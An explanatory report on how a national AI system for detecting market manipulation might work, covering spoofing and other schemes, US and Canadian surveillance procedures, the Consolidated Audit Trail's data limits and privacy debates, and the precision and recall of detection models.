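# A national AI system for detecting market manipulation: how reliable it could be and how its failures could be verified

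## Market manipulation and how it is watched for

Market manipulation is conduct that gives other investors a false picture of the supply, demand or price of a security, usually so that the manipulator can buy for less or sell for more. Exchanges, brokers and regulators look for it with surveillance systems, which combine trading records, software that flags suspicious activity, and people who review what the software flags. A national AI system would examine every order and trade in a country's markets. Parts of such a system already run in the United States, Canada, Australia, India and South Korea.

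### The order book

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a security. It usually names a quantity and the worst price the trader will accept. The exchange keeps the orders that have not yet found a counterparty in an order book, which ranks them by price. For the shares of an invented company, the book at noon might look like this:

| Buyers will pay | Shares | Sellers will accept | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
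| $9.99 | 500 | $10.01 | 200 |
| $9.98 | 300 | $10.02 | 400 |
| $9.97 | 600 | $10.03 | 300 |

These orders don't trade with each other because the highest price a buyer will pay is two cents below the lowest price a seller will accept. Someone then sends an order to buy 300 shares for up to $10.02 each. The exchange matches it with the cheapest sellers first, so the buyer gets 200 shares at $10.01 and 100 at $10.02, for $3,004 in all. This honest purchase has raised the lowest asking price by a cent, to $10.02.

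Suppose another trader offers to buy 100 shares at $9.98. Her order waits behind the 300 shares already bid for at that price, and she can change or cancel it until somebody sells to her. If she cancels, no trade results, but while the order stood, everyone watching the book could count it as demand.

### Four kinds of manipulation

Spoofing exploits that visibility. A trader who wants to buy places large sell orders that she means to cancel, so that other sellers expect a fall and lower their prices. *The Law Surrounding Spoofing in the Derivatives and Securities Markets*, by the law firm Milbank, describes this sequence. In the noon book, buying 900 shares at once would use up every sell order and cost $9,019. A spoofer instead places a genuine order to buy 900 shares at $10.00, then adds sell orders for 9,000 shares between $10.04 and $10.06, so that 9,900 shares appear to be on offer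 instead of 900. The real sellers expect the price to fall and accept $10.00. The spoofer gets her shares for $9,000, saving $19, and cancels her sell orders.

Spoofers repeat the cycle because of sums like that. According to *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning* (Lin and Yang, 2025), they often place the false orders at several prices within milliseconds, and below the best two levels of the book, where other traders can see them but are unlikely to execute them.

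Marking the close means trading near the end of the day to push the closing or settlement price. For example, a fund that owns a million shares could buy a few thousand more in the last minute, lifting the close by 20 cents and the stated value of its holding by $200,000. Sometimes unexecuted orders are enough to move the price. *Surveillance in Australian FICC Markets*, by the surveillance vendor TradingHub, describes a case in electricity futures, where the daily settlement price depended partly on the last unexecuted orders. Clients of a large Australian bank placed suspicious orders moments before the calculation. The bank's controls missed them because a parameter was set wrongly, and in 2024 a disciplinary panel fined the bank A$4.995 million.

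In wash trading, a trader sells shares from one of her accounts to another, so the public record shows a trade although the owner hasn't changed. In a pump and dump, people buy a little-traded share, promote it to raise its price, and sell to those who believed them. Smith (2026), in *Statement of Bryan Smith*, testimony to the US Congress, describes a 2025 case in which people in China posed on social media as American investment advisers, drove up a share's price with promises of huge returns, and sold their shares for millions.

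### Why the law looks past the trade

Very few of these trading patterns are illegal in themselves. Traders cancel orders all day, and a pension fund may buy in the last minute of trading because it has promised its clients the closing price. US law therefore depends mostly on the trader's purpose. The section of the U.S. Code on *Manipulation of security prices* forbids certain transactions when someone makes them "for the purpose of creating a false or misleading appearance of active trading". The first transactions it lists are wash trades, which involve no change in beneficial ownership.

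In futures markets, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission enforces a statute that defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before execution (CFTC, 2013). The same statute separately bans intentional or reckless disregard for orderly trading during the closing period. Recklessness is not enough for spoofing. According to King & Spalding's *Spoofing US Law and Enforcement*, the authorities must always prove that the individual intended to cancel.

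A dealer who withdraws her sell orders because a related share has just risen can leave nearly the same record as a spoofer who withdraws hers because she has finished buying. An AI system can score that record, but evidence of the trader's purpose has to come from repetition over weeks, messages, and what the trader says under questioning. So an alert only indicates that some activity deserves human review.

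### From alert to charge

In the United States, the first duty to watch for manipulation falls on brokers, who deal most closely with customers. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the not-for-profit body that regulates American brokers, requires each firm to have a process "reasonably designed" to detect manipulative trades, according to the consultancy Capco's *FINRA Guidance Indicates Need to Strengthen Trade Surveillance and Related Compliance Activities*. Exchanges must also police their own members, but many hire FINRA to do it. FINRA's chief executive, Cook, says in *Advancing FINRA's Mission With AI* that it does this for 26 self-regulatory bodies, which run 35 share and options exchanges. Government agencies sit above all of these bodies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brings civil cases over securities, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC)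 brings them over futures, and the Department of Justice prosecutes wilful violations as crimes.

Canada's arrangement is simpler. The Canadian Investment Regulatory Organization (CIRO), a self-regulatory body, watches share trading on all the country's marketplaces. When its software raises an alert, surveillance staff look at the pattern. If they still suspect a violation, they pass it to a review team for a preliminary investigation, according to CIRO's *Trade Surveillance*, and that team sends cases with evidence to CIRO's enforcement staff or to the provincial and territorial regulators. Enforcement staff assess the case and then investigate it. They can close it at either step, or they may bring it before a hearing panel after investigating. CIRO can discipline only the firms and people it regulates, so suspected offences by their clients go to the provincial and territorial regulators.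 The review team made 86 such referrals in the year to March 2026, 32 of them for manipulation, according to CIRO's *Enforcement Report 2026* (2026).

FINRA's procedure has more stages, which Hopper describes in *Working on the Front Lines of Investor Protection*, written when she headed FINRA's enforcement department. An enforcement attorney gathers the facts, including any that favour the suspect, and recommends formal action, informal action or none. At least two senior managers review the recommendation. An office independent of the enforcement department must then approve any settlement or complaint, and a contested complaint goes to a hearing officer and two panellists from the industry. Many matters end without formal action, some because the evidence is thin and others because informal action seems enough.

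The number of charges is therefore a poor measure of how much manipulation took place. It is also an imprecise measure of how much surveillance caught, because cases also start from complaints and tips. In the 2025 pump and dump, by Smith's account, the lead came from a brokerage firm that contacted FINRA about unusual proceeds. FINRA passed the information to the FBI and the Department of Justice, investigators seized over $200 million, and seven people were later indicted. Smith credits FINRA's surveillance and its briefings to firms with helping to make this possible, and he may well be right.

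A firm can also drop alerts at the first step, before investigating them. *Automated System Monitoring Failures Lead to $1 Million FINRA Fine*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a broker called Velocity that replaced its surveillance platform in July 2023. The new platform produced about 15.2 million alerts, including alerts for spoofing and wash trading. Velocity closed nearly all of them without investigation, and in early 2025 more than 5.2 million still awaited review. If any of those alerts concerned real manipulation, the surveillance system as a whole missed it even though the software had detected it.

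### What a national system would add

The hypothetical national system has four defining features: one body runs it, it takes in every order, it uses AI for scoring, and it works in real time. Each of these features already exists somewhere.

Canada and Australia each have a single body for market surveillance, at least for shares. The Australian government decided in 2009 to move surveillance from the stock exchange to the public regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, and ASIC (2010) announced the purchase of a surveillance system. The United States still divides surveillance among several bodies, but it has the fullest record of orders. Its Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders and trades in shares and listed options, is the only source that gives regulators order-level information across markets, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated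 Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026).

AI scoring is also already in use. *Deep Learning* (FINRA, 2022) reported that by January 2022 FINRA had moved most of its manipulation surveillance to deep learning, which uses neural networks that learn patterns from examples.

Canada is ahead of the United States in real-time monitoring. *Market Regulation*, a page from the Toronto exchange (TSX), calls the exchange's supervisor, CIRO, the only North American regulator to protect investors in real time, and describes its alerts as statistical and rule-based. However, CIRO's *About Canadian Investment Regulatory Organization* says that staff compare derivatives with the underlying shares only the next day. In Australia, ASIC (2013) introduced a system that looks for suspicious trading in real time and across markets.

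A national system on the hypothetical plan would combine the real-time operation of the Canadian system with the scale of the American one, which is not trivial. When CIRO's predecessor, IIROC, introduced the present Canadian software, it expected to process just over a billion messages a day at peak. FINRA now monitors a little under a trillion market events on an average day, according to Smith. The two bodies may count differently, and the Canadian figure dates from about 2019, but the gap is still enormous, and real-time scoring in a market of American size would have to handle the larger volume.

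### Four numbers and two questions

Whether such a system is any good depends on how its alerts line up with the truth. Take 100,000 episodes of trading, each an hour of one trader's activity in one share, and suppose that 100 of them are manipulation. The figures are invented:

| | Manipulation | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 80 | 999 | 1,079 |
| No alert | 20 | 98,901 | 98,921 |

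Recall is the share of real manipulation that the system flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of alerts that concern real manipulation, here 80 out of 1,079, or about 7%. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate activity that the system flags, here 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. The base rate is the share of all activity that is manipulative, here 0.1%. About thirteen in fourteen alerts are false, even with a false-positive rate of only 1%, because there is so much more legitimate activity than manipulation. If the regulator lowers the threshold, the score above which the system raises an alert, the system catches more manipulation but also flags more legitimate activity.

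Tests of detection models show the same tension. Lin and Yang took order-book data for Cisco, Tesla and Intel shares from a single day in 2015, inserted artificial spoofing, and compared a range of models. Their best result had a recall of 0.952 and a precision of 0.402, meaning that the model found about 95 of every 100 inserted cases and about 60 of every 100 alerts were false. They could calculate recall because they had inserted the manipulation themselves. They treated the rest of the data as free of manipulation because none had been reported, though some may have gone unreported.

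A regulator watching a live market has no such list of answers. Its staff can investigate the 1,079 alerts and get a fair estimate of precision. But the 20 missed cases are among the 98,921 episodes that the system did not flag, and staff have no reason to investigate those. If the market actually contained 400 cases of manipulation and the system still caught the same 80, recall would be 20% instead of 80%, but the regulator would still see 1,079 alerts, 80 of them correct.

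Even if the system detected manipulation reliably, its failures might still go undiscovered. If it had raised no alert during an event like the Flash Crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, the public would not know afterwards whether no manipulation had occurred or the system had missed it.

Morrison Foerster reports that from December 2019 to December 2022, Velocity had not switched on the part of its software that looks for prearranged trades, even after other firms had asked about more than 40 of its customers. That part raised no alerts during those three years, but promptly produced more than 10,000 once Velocity turned it on.

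## What the system would see: orders, identities and delays

A surveillance system can score only the records it receives. In the United States those records would come from the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). The exchanges and FINRA jointly own the CAT, and a FINRA subsidiary operates it. In November the SEC (2026) proposed to take control of the CAT while keeping substantially the same data.

### One order's history

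The spoofer in the noon order book wanted to buy 900 shares at $10.00 and offered 9,000 shares that she did not mean to sell. Suppose one of her false orders, to sell 3,000 shares at $10.04, went through an online broker to an exchange, and she cancelled it two seconds later. The broker reports to the CAT that it received the order, giving the stock, price, quantity, time and a code for her account. It also reports that it sent the order to the exchange. The exchange reports that the order arrived and then that she cancelled it. If somebody had bought the shares, the exchange would have reported that too.

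These reports come from two organisations, so the operator has to link them, using a method the SEC calls a "daisy chain". Each report shares an order identifier with the next, which lets the operator match the broker's record of sending the order with the exchange's record of receiving it. The operator then gives the whole chain a single number. A regulator can trace an order from the customer's instruction to the cancellation, even if it passes through three brokers on its way to an exchange.

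The account code has meaning only at the broker that issued it, so it can't show that customers of two brokers are the same person. The CAT has a separate customer identifier for that. The broker mathematically transforms the customer's Social Security number and sends only the result to an isolated part of the CAT, which transforms it again to produce the identifier. The CAT never holds the Social Security number, and the identifier is never disclosed to the broker. Because the same Social Security number always produces the same identifier, regulators can follow one customer across brokers and exchanges.

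Identifiers work less well for foreign customers. The SEC accepts that a foreigner who opens one account with a passport and another with a driving licence could end up with two identifiers and look like two people. This weakness matters because the people behind the 2025 pump and dump that Smith described were in China.

### What completed trades leave out

Before the CAT, American regulators relied heavily on "blue sheets", questionnaires that once went out to brokers on blue paper and have been electronic since the late 1980s. They are still in use. A regulator asks a broker about its trading in some share, and the broker has ten business days to answer. The answer covers completed trades only. For the spoofing in the noon book, the two sources would contain the following:

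| | CAT | Blue sheets |
|---|---|---|
| Her order to buy 900 shares at $10.00 | Yes | No |
| Her sell orders for 9,000 shares | Yes | No |
| Her purchase of 900 shares | Yes | Yes |
| Her cancellation of the sell orders | Yes | No |
| Her name and address | No | Yes |

An investigator with only the blue sheets would learn that a named woman bought 900 shares a cent above the best bid, which is ordinary. The orders that made it spoofing never became trades. No model could recover those orders from a list of trades, because many different order books could have produced the same purchase.

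Trade records can still help detect some kinds of manipulation. A wash trade is a completed trade, and the blue sheets have the names needed to show that one person was on both sides of it. They can also identify a fund that buys shares in the last minute to raise the closing price. But a system that took in "every transaction", meaning only completed trades, could not detect spoofing.

### The volume of data

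The CAT is so big because of cancelled orders. The plan the SEC approved for it in 2016 assumed about 58 billion records a day. In 2024 the CAT took in 154 trillion events, according to the SEC's concept release of April 2026. That is about 611 billion per trading day, or 26 million a second if they arrived evenly over a six-and-a-half-hour session.

Much of the growth has come from options. A single share can have hundreds of options on it, and when the share's price moves, dealers revise their quotes on all of them. The median daily number of options quotes rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion by March 2025.

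The SEC has responded partly by letting the operator do less with dealers' options quotes. These quotes make up about 98% of the events on options exchanges, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System* (2026), the March order that changed many of the CAT's rules. Since a December 2024 amendment, the operator only checks the quotes on arrival and need not link them into histories. If a dealer used her quotes to spoof options, the evidence would be in the CAT, but regulators would have to link the quotes themselves.

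### Six days to a finished record

The CAT doesn't work in real time. This is the timetable in the concept release, with all times Eastern:

| Days after the trade | What happens |
|---|---|
| Day 1, 8 a.m. | Brokers and exchanges must have sent their reports |
| Day 1, noon | The operator tells them about errors |
| Day 2, 8 a.m. | Regulators get the raw data, without links |
| Day 3, 8 a.m. | Brokers and exchanges must have sent corrections |
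| Day 6, 8 a.m. | Regulators get corrected and linked histories |

The March 2026 order changed the last deadline, which had been day 5, and moved the raw data from noon on day 1 to the morning of day 2. The operator expected to need three to six months for the change, which should save $1.5 million to $2 million a year.

Regulators also used to receive a provisional set of linked histories by 9 p.m. on day 1, according to Katten's *Declawing The CAT* (2025), a law firm's summary of an earlier round of cuts. Now they have to request it. If they ask before 4 a.m. on day 2, the operator should generally deliver by 9 p.m. that day, and later requests take about 14 hours. Each run costs roughly $8,000 to $12,000. The SEC thought the change acceptable because the exchanges and FINRA said they relied on the final histories anyway, and because the CAT's predecessor did not deliver until day 8.

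The six-day delay makes the linked data unusable for a system meant to raise alerts while the manipulation is still going on, though it hardly matters for an investigation that will last two years.

The record is still not quite complete on day 6, because some reports arrive late. The operator used to rebuild complete order histories to include them. According to Katten, the SEC ended that practice in 2025 but kept a lighter quarterly process covering trade dates in the past three years. An auditor who retrieves an order's history a year later may therefore find a slightly different record from the one a model scored in the first week.

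### Clocks that disagree

The sequence of events matters a great deal in a spoofing case, because cancelling an order just after the genuine purchase is suspicious, while cancelling it just before suggests some other reason. The sequence is rarely in doubt within one exchange, which records everything in its own order book. It is harder to establish when the events come from different organisations with different clocks.

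FINRA's Rule 6820 allows a broker's clock for electronic orders to differ from the national atomic clock by up to 50 milliseconds. Suppose the spoofer buys through broker A and places her false orders through broker B, and that their records show this:

| | Recorded time | Earliest true time | Latest true time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: her purchase is complete | 12:00:00.030 | 11:59:59.980 | 12:00:00.080 |
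| B: she asks to cancel | 12:00:00.070 | 12:00:00.020 | 12:00:00.120 |

According to the firms' records, she cancelled 40 milliseconds after she got her shares. If A's clock was 50 milliseconds slow and B's was 50 milliseconds fast, she actually cancelled 60 milliseconds before she got them. If the errors were reversed, she cancelled 140 milliseconds after. Both firms have complied with the rule, but nobody can tell from their records which event came first. If both orders went to the same exchange, the exchange's own times would show the order of events.

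Averaging over a hundred similar episodes would cancel out the errors in the two clocks only if those errors were random. A clock that is 50 milliseconds behind at noon may stay that far behind all week, which would put the same error in every episode.

Timestamps are less precise for orders that people handle by hand. The SEC lets firms record these times only to the second, as FINRA (2026) notes in its reply to the concept release. If two manual orders occur in the same second, the records don't show which came first.

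### A code instead of a name

The original plan for the CAT included the names, addresses, birth dates and Social Security numbers of investors. The SEC has removed these in stages. It dropped Social Security numbers in 2020, and the names, addresses and birth years of American individuals in February 2025. In January 2026 it extended the 2025 change to foreigners and companies, and allowed the exchanges and FINRA to delete the personal details that the CAT already held. The March 2026 order abolished the customer database and the codes that identified large traders and legal entities. The CAT still has the customer identifier and a few facts about each account, such as its type, its branch office and the broker's representative who looks after it.

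To identify who is behind suspicious trading, a regulator now looks up all the account codes linked to the customer identifier and asks each broker for the names of the account owners. The regulator has to send these requests manually because the blue-sheet system uses neither the identifier nor the account codes. The reverse search is easier, since an official who has someone's Social Security number can use it to look up that person's identifier and, through it, their trading.

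Withholding customers' identities from the model weakens detection fairly little. A model that scores orders has to link the false orders and the genuine one to the same person, and the identifier is enough for that. Nobody needs to know who that person is until a human reviewer picks up the alert. However, the model can't detect that five customers share an address.

### What falls outside

The CAT covers listed shares, listed options and shares that trade over the counter, but not futures, bonds or currencies. Regulators have separate systems for bond trades, and the CFTC rather than the SEC oversees futures. If someone pushed down the price of an index future to buy the underlying shares cheaply, the CAT would contain the share purchases but not the futures trades that lowered the share prices.

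There are gaps in the covered securities too. The concept release lists several exemptions that the SEC has granted because reporting would be difficult or costly:

- Exchanges need not report what brokers and dealers call out on a trading floor until July 2030.
- Dealers who answer an electronic request for a price need not report the answer if they would still have to confirm it before a trade.
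- Until January 2028, some brokers need not link a customer's order to the larger order in which they bundled it.

The first two exemptions probably lose little information, since any trade that follows is still recorded in the CAT. The exemption for bundled orders is a bigger problem. A broker might combine forty customers' orders into one order for 50,000 shares and send it to an exchange. If the broker's order-taking software has no direct link to its trading software, the CAT contains all forty orders and the combined one but doesn't show that they are connected. A surveillance system could then flag the combined order without being able to identify the customers behind it.

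More generally, FINRA notes that only exchanges, FINRA itself and their members report to the CAT. If people trade a covered share without going through any of these, nobody has to report the trade.

### Deletion after three years

Until 2025 the operator had to keep CAT data for six years. The March 2026 order lets it delete dealers' options quotes after six months and all other data after three years. The SEC considers the older data of limited value compared with the cost of storing them. Between January and November 2025, regulators made 38,028 requests through one of the CAT's search tools, and only 750 (2%) were for dates more than three years back.

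The same order acknowledges the difficulty. The government generally has five years to bring a case for securities fraud, so for the last two of those years the most useful evidence may no longer be in the CAT. Suppose someone reports in 2030 that a trader they used to work with was spoofing in early 2026. Unless a regulator had saved a copy of the CAT data, it would have to request records from the firms. The blue sheets would show the trader's name and trades but not the cancelled orders. Exchanges must still keep their own records, including cancelled orders, for five years. But those records generally identify the broker that sent an order, not the customer, so someone would have to link the two by hand.

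Archiving was the obvious alternative to deletion. The SEC had already allowed the operator to move data older than three years into slow, cheap storage and delete it after five, and brokers' representatives asked the SEC to consider that approach again. The operator estimated that cheap storage would save $7.2 million to $9.8 million a year, and deletion $8.8 million to $12 million. Deletion would therefore save only about $2 million a year more, out of a budget of roughly $150 million, which seems too little to justify losing the data. Regulators rarely look at old data, but they are likely to do so when somebody suspects that surveillance failed.

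### India and the European Union

In 2007, the Securities and Exchange Board of India made the taxpayer's permanent account number the sole identifier for everyone who trades in securities. Brokers register each client with the exchange under that number and enter the client's code with every order. An Indian exchange can therefore tell whose order it is while the order is still in the book, and can immediately add up one investor's orders across several brokers. But the code identifies the registered owner of the account, who may have lent the account to somebody else.

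The European Union identifies investors just as firmly but collects less about what they do. Under Article 26 of its Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation, investment firms must report their trades to the national regulator by the end of the next working day. Each report names the buyer and seller, with a date of birth and national identifier for individuals, and identifies the person or algorithm that made the investment decision. The reports cover futures and other derivatives that trade on European venues, which the CAT does not, but they include only completed trades. Firms and trading venues must keep order records for five years, and a regulator that wants to see cancelled orders has to request them.

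The European reports have much the same gap as the American blue sheets, although regulators receive them much faster and without having to request them. A model that used only these reports could look for wash trades across the shares and futures markets, which is impossible with the CAT, but it could not look for spoofing. The Indian arrangement gives a surveillance system the most information, but investors have less privacy under it than under the others.

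### The case for collecting less

Almost none of the people whose trades the CAT records are suspected of wrongdoing. The American Securities Association, a trade group, has argued that collecting their personal information violates the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches. PLANADVISER's *Consolidated Audit Trail Revamp Backed by SIFMA, Investment Trade Groups* reports that trade groups have also complained of "Orwellian" threats to investors' privacy. A more practical worry is theft, because a single database with the name, address and trading history of every investor in the country would be a very attractive target for hackers. The SEC accepted this argument and decided that the regulatory benefit of holding the personal details no longer justified the risk.

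The other complaint is that the CAT costs much more to run than expected. In 2016 the SEC estimated about $55.8 million a year. The first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million, and after the cuts the latest budget for 2026 is about $147 million. SIFMA (2026), which represents brokers, wants the SEC to replace blue sheets for shares and listed options with a secure system. Through it, regulators could ask firms to identify the accounts behind trading that regulators had flagged in the CAT.

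FINRA supports the cuts but insists on keeping the core of the system. It uses CAT data to look for spoofing, insider trading and manipulation across products, and it argues that no single exchange could supply a trading record covering them all. FINRA is hardly neutral, since its subsidiary operates the CAT, but the SEC has also cited CAT data in prosecuting an alleged $47 million front-running scheme, according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*. Front-running means trading ahead of orders that the trader knows are coming.

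The two sides come closest to agreeing on the customer identifier. In December 2025 the exchanges and FINRA asked for comments on abolishing it, although the New York Stock Exchange had told the SEC that July that it needed the identifier to meet its legal obligations. Industry groups also worried that regulators who could no longer follow a customer through the CAT would send brokers more requests for information, and the identifier stayed in place.

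Keeping a code for detection and leaving the names with the brokers looks like a sensible compromise, and its main drawback is delay. It protects investors well against a thief, who would get a great many trades but no names, but less well against an official who has a grudge and knows their Social Security number. The SEC has asked for suggestions on how to stop regulators' staff from using the CAT to target people out of personal or political animus, a problem that deleting names does not solve.

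### What "every transaction in real time" could mean

Collecting every order in real time is a better aim than collecting every trade, because spoofing is done by placing orders. This is quite achievable for a single exchange. The exchange produces the record itself as it matches buyers with sellers, so software can score each order moments after it arrives, much as CIRO's does in Canada.

Live detection is harder across a whole country. The United States has 29 stock and options exchanges and roughly 40 other trading systems. A regulator could take a live feed from each of them, and the SEC already collects several such feeds for shares. But the SEC says that even combined, these feeds don't allow it to follow an order from the customer to its final outcome. Suppose the spoofer places her false orders on one exchange through broker B and makes her genuine purchase on another through broker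 A. In the live data, she would appear to be two unrelated customers, one who bought shares and one who cancelled her orders. The regulator could connect them only when the CAT delivers its linked histories on day 6.

An American system would therefore have to score everything twice. A first pass on the live feeds could catch manipulation that one trader carries out on one exchange through one broker. A second pass, six days later, could use better data to look for the rest, but it would be too late to stop it.

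A country could shorten the wait by putting an investor's code on every order, as India does. Some delay would remain because firms need time to correct mistakes and clocks are not perfectly synchronized. The codes would also require sending an identifier for each customer to every exchange throughout the day, whereas US policy has been moving towards holding less customer information in one place. Currently, a US regulator who wanted to stop a spoofer the same afternoon would know which broker had sent the orders but would have to call the broker to find out whose they were.

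## How detection models produce alerts, and how many are false

Records arrive from a single exchange within seconds, or from the CAT after six days. Software then has to pick out the few that a person should review. It summarises each stretch of trading in a handful of numbers, turns those numbers into a score, and compares the score with the threshold.

### From orders to an alert

Engineers call the summary numbers features. The spoofer in the noon order book bought 900 shares and cancelled sell orders for 9,000. If she cancelled one second after getting her shares, some useful features would be:

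| Feature | Her value |
|---|---|
| Shares cancelled for each share bought | 10 |
| Her part of all the sell orders on display | 91% |
| Time from her purchase to her cancellations | 1 second |

A formula might turn these values into a score of 0.97 out of 1. Her trading then goes to a reviewer if the threshold is 0.95, but not if it is 0.98.

Real models use more features and calculate them continuously. Lin and Yang used 13, including the average size of recent cancellations at the best price and the time since the previous event in the order book. Their software scores overlapping sequences of 25 events, so it has to combine several scores to evaluate any one moment.

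The length of the sequence a model examines limits what it can find. Spoofing that lasts two seconds disappears in an hourly average, and a pump and dump that takes three weeks can't be recognized from 25 events. A national system would therefore need to run many models side by side, as Cook says FINRA already does. The models would differ mainly in where their scoring formulas come from.

### Fixed rules

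In the oldest method, an expert writes the formula. A rule for spoofing might raise an alert whenever a trader buys or sells shares and, within ten seconds, cancels orders for at least five times as many shares on the other side of the book. The expert doesn't need past cases to write the rule, and a reviewer can easily see why it raised an alert.

But a spoofer who guesses the rule can avoid it by cancelling only four times as many shares, or by waiting eleven seconds. The thresholds also have to suit the share, because dealers cancel far more orders in some shares than in others. Brokers often get this wrong. *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a summary by the law firm Sidley, lists FINRA's findings that firms had set thresholds improperly or had not tailored them to the type of security or account.

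Rules can work well with good data. *Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) describes a study in which an expert-designed decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, picked out likely spoofing in a Brazilian brokerage's records, which had a consistent identifier for each trader. More often, rules loose enough to catch most misconduct also flag much ordinary business. In a test on money-laundering alerts, *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) found that fixed rules caught 78% of the true cases (recall), but only 18% of the cases they flagged were true (precision).

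### Models trained on labelled cases

Researchers can let a model derive the formula from labeled examples instead of writing it themselves. The simplest such model, logistic regression, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels.

In *ReguSim*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression on 900 artificial trading records and tested it on 900 others, half of them manipulation. Its recall and precision were both about 90%, compared with 72% and 80% for fixed rules, and it made no mistakes on spoofing or marking the close. The test was easier than detecting real manipulation, because one program generated both the training and test records from the same kinds of template, and real manipulators change their methods.

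Labels for real manipulation come mostly from enforcement cases, which are few and incomplete. If the training data contains 100 episodes of spoofing and the regulator caught only 20, the other 80 are labelled "legitimate", and training penalises the model each time it flags one of them. If the 20 all involved large orders through one broker and the 80 involved small orders through several, the model will learn to flag large orders through one broker and miss the kind of spoofing the regulator missed.

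Testing the model against the same labels would not reveal this problem. A model that flagged all 100 episodes and nothing else would seem to have a precision of 20%, and one that flagged only the 20 known episodes would seem perfect. Cases take years, so the labels are also old by the time a model can use them.

Some researchers make their own labels. *Detecting and Triaging Spoofing using Temporal Convolutional Networks* (Kularatnam and Stathaki, 2024) describes an algorithm that labels order-book data and a neural network trained to predict those labels. The network chose between spoofing by buyers, spoofing by sellers and neither, and it matched the algorithm's label 86% of the time. Accuracy can be high simply because most of the data has the same label. The network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low, was only 46%. Even a perfect F1 score would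 only have shown that the network agreed with the labelling algorithm.

### Models that flag departures from normal

An autoencoder needs no labels. It is a neural network that compresses the features into fewer numbers, then rebuilds an approximation of the original features from them. Researchers train it on ordinary trading data until it rebuilds that data accurately. The gap between the original and rebuilt features, called the reconstruction error, is the score.

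Consider an invented autoencoder with two features, the shares in cancelled buy orders and in cancelled sell orders each minute. Only one number fits through the middle. In ordinary trading the two features are about equal, so the network learns to keep their average and use it for both. The error here is the average of the two squared differences:

| | Cancelled buys | Cancelled sells | Rebuilt as | Error |
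|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary minute | 3,900 | 4,100 | 4,000 and 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Minute with spoofing | 500 | 9,500 | 5,000 and 5,000 | 20,250,000 |

The autoencoder was not trained on spoofing, but it gives the second minute an error about 2,000 times as large. It would do the same if a company announced good news and dealers withdrew offers to sell 9,500 shares at the old price. An autoencoder measures how unusual trading is, and most unusual trading is honest. An autoencoder can also miss spoofing if it was common in the training data, because the network will have learned to reconstruct it with little error.

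Two other standard methods have the same weakness. An isolation forest splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate each point from the rest. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around ordinary data and flags whatever falls outside it.

Without labels, it is also hard to know whether any of these models works. *A Clustering-Based Framework for Identifying Suspicious Trading Patterns in Capital Market* (2026) sorted more than a million trades on the Dhaka Stock Exchange into groups and flagged 2.02% of them, or more than 20,000. Its main measure of success was how cleanly the groups separated, and it had no confirmed cases to compare with the flagged trades. Neela (2026), in *AIMM-X*, found 233 suspicious periods in 24 shares during 2024 and had no way to measure precision either. He describes the output as "triage rather than accusation", which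 seems right.

### An order-book model with a few labels

Lin and Yang's model combines an autoencoder with a small number of labels. One network learns to compress and rebuild the best five price levels on each side of the order book. A second network takes that compressed version and the 13 features as input. It learns to rebuild this input, and also to produce similar internal descriptions for sequences with the same label and different descriptions for sequences with different labels. A one-class support vector machine, fitted only to normal sequences, then scores the descriptions.

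An otherwise similar network that learned only to rebuild its input, without labels, had a recall of 73% and a precision of 24%. Adding the labels raised recall to 95% and precision to 40%, even though only 388 of the 1.24 million orders in the training data were manipulated.

However, all the manipulation followed the same pattern. Lin and Yang inserted a genuine order two to three times the average size and 10 to 15 false orders on the other side, then cancelled the false orders 100 to 500 milliseconds after the genuine one traded. The 388 labelled orders were exactly the kind used in the test. A regulator's few labels would be much less representative.

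### Ten days of alleged manipulation in India

Tests against real cases are rarer. *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution* (Chen and Hybinette, 2026) uses two enforcement actions that list the dates of the alleged manipulation. Most of the study concerns options on BANKNIFTY, an index of Indian bank shares. In a 2025 interim order, the Indian regulator, SEBI, alleged that the trading firm Jane Street had moved the index to profit from options on it. Jane Street contests the allegation.

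SEBI listed 18 days of alleged manipulation. It alleged that on 15 of them the firm pushed the index up and then let it fall or drove it back down. On 17 January 2024, for example, the index rose 600 points within minutes and then fell for the rest of the day. On the other three days, the alleged method was marking the close.

Chen and Hybinette looked for the rise and reversal in the options' Delta, the amount an option's price moves when the index moves one point. They averaged Delta over 15 minutes and measured how much the average changed each minute, which they call Delta velocity. Delta velocity jumps during both the rise and the reversal, but hourly data would flatten these jumps. The models' other two features were the option's price and its implied volatility, the size of future price swings that this price implies.

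The procedure kept the test data separate. The models trained on 2022, a year with no listed days. The researchers then used 2023, with eight listed days, to set two thresholds, one for flagging a single minute of trading in an option and one for the proportion of flagged minutes that would trigger an alert for the whole day. They fixed both before looking at the labels for 2024, which had 209 trading days, ten of them on SEBI's list. The results were:

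| Model | Listed days flagged | All days flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 10 of 10 | 41 | 24% |
| Autoencoder weighted by market regime | 10 of 10 | 41 | 24% |
| One-class support vector machine | 9 of 10 | 42 | 21% |
| Autoencoder that reads minutes in sequence | 9 of 10 | 47 | 19% |
| Isolation forest | 8 of 10 | 31 | 26% |
| Type-specific isolation forest | 8 of 10 | 34 | 24% |
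| Separate autoencoder for each regime | 7 of 10 | 26 | 27% |

The plain autoencoder flagged 41 days, including all ten that SEBI had listed, for a precision of 24.4%. Choosing 41 days at random would have caught about two of the ten, so the model had detected a real pattern. But it flagged a fifth of all trading days, including 31 of the 199 that SEBI had not listed.

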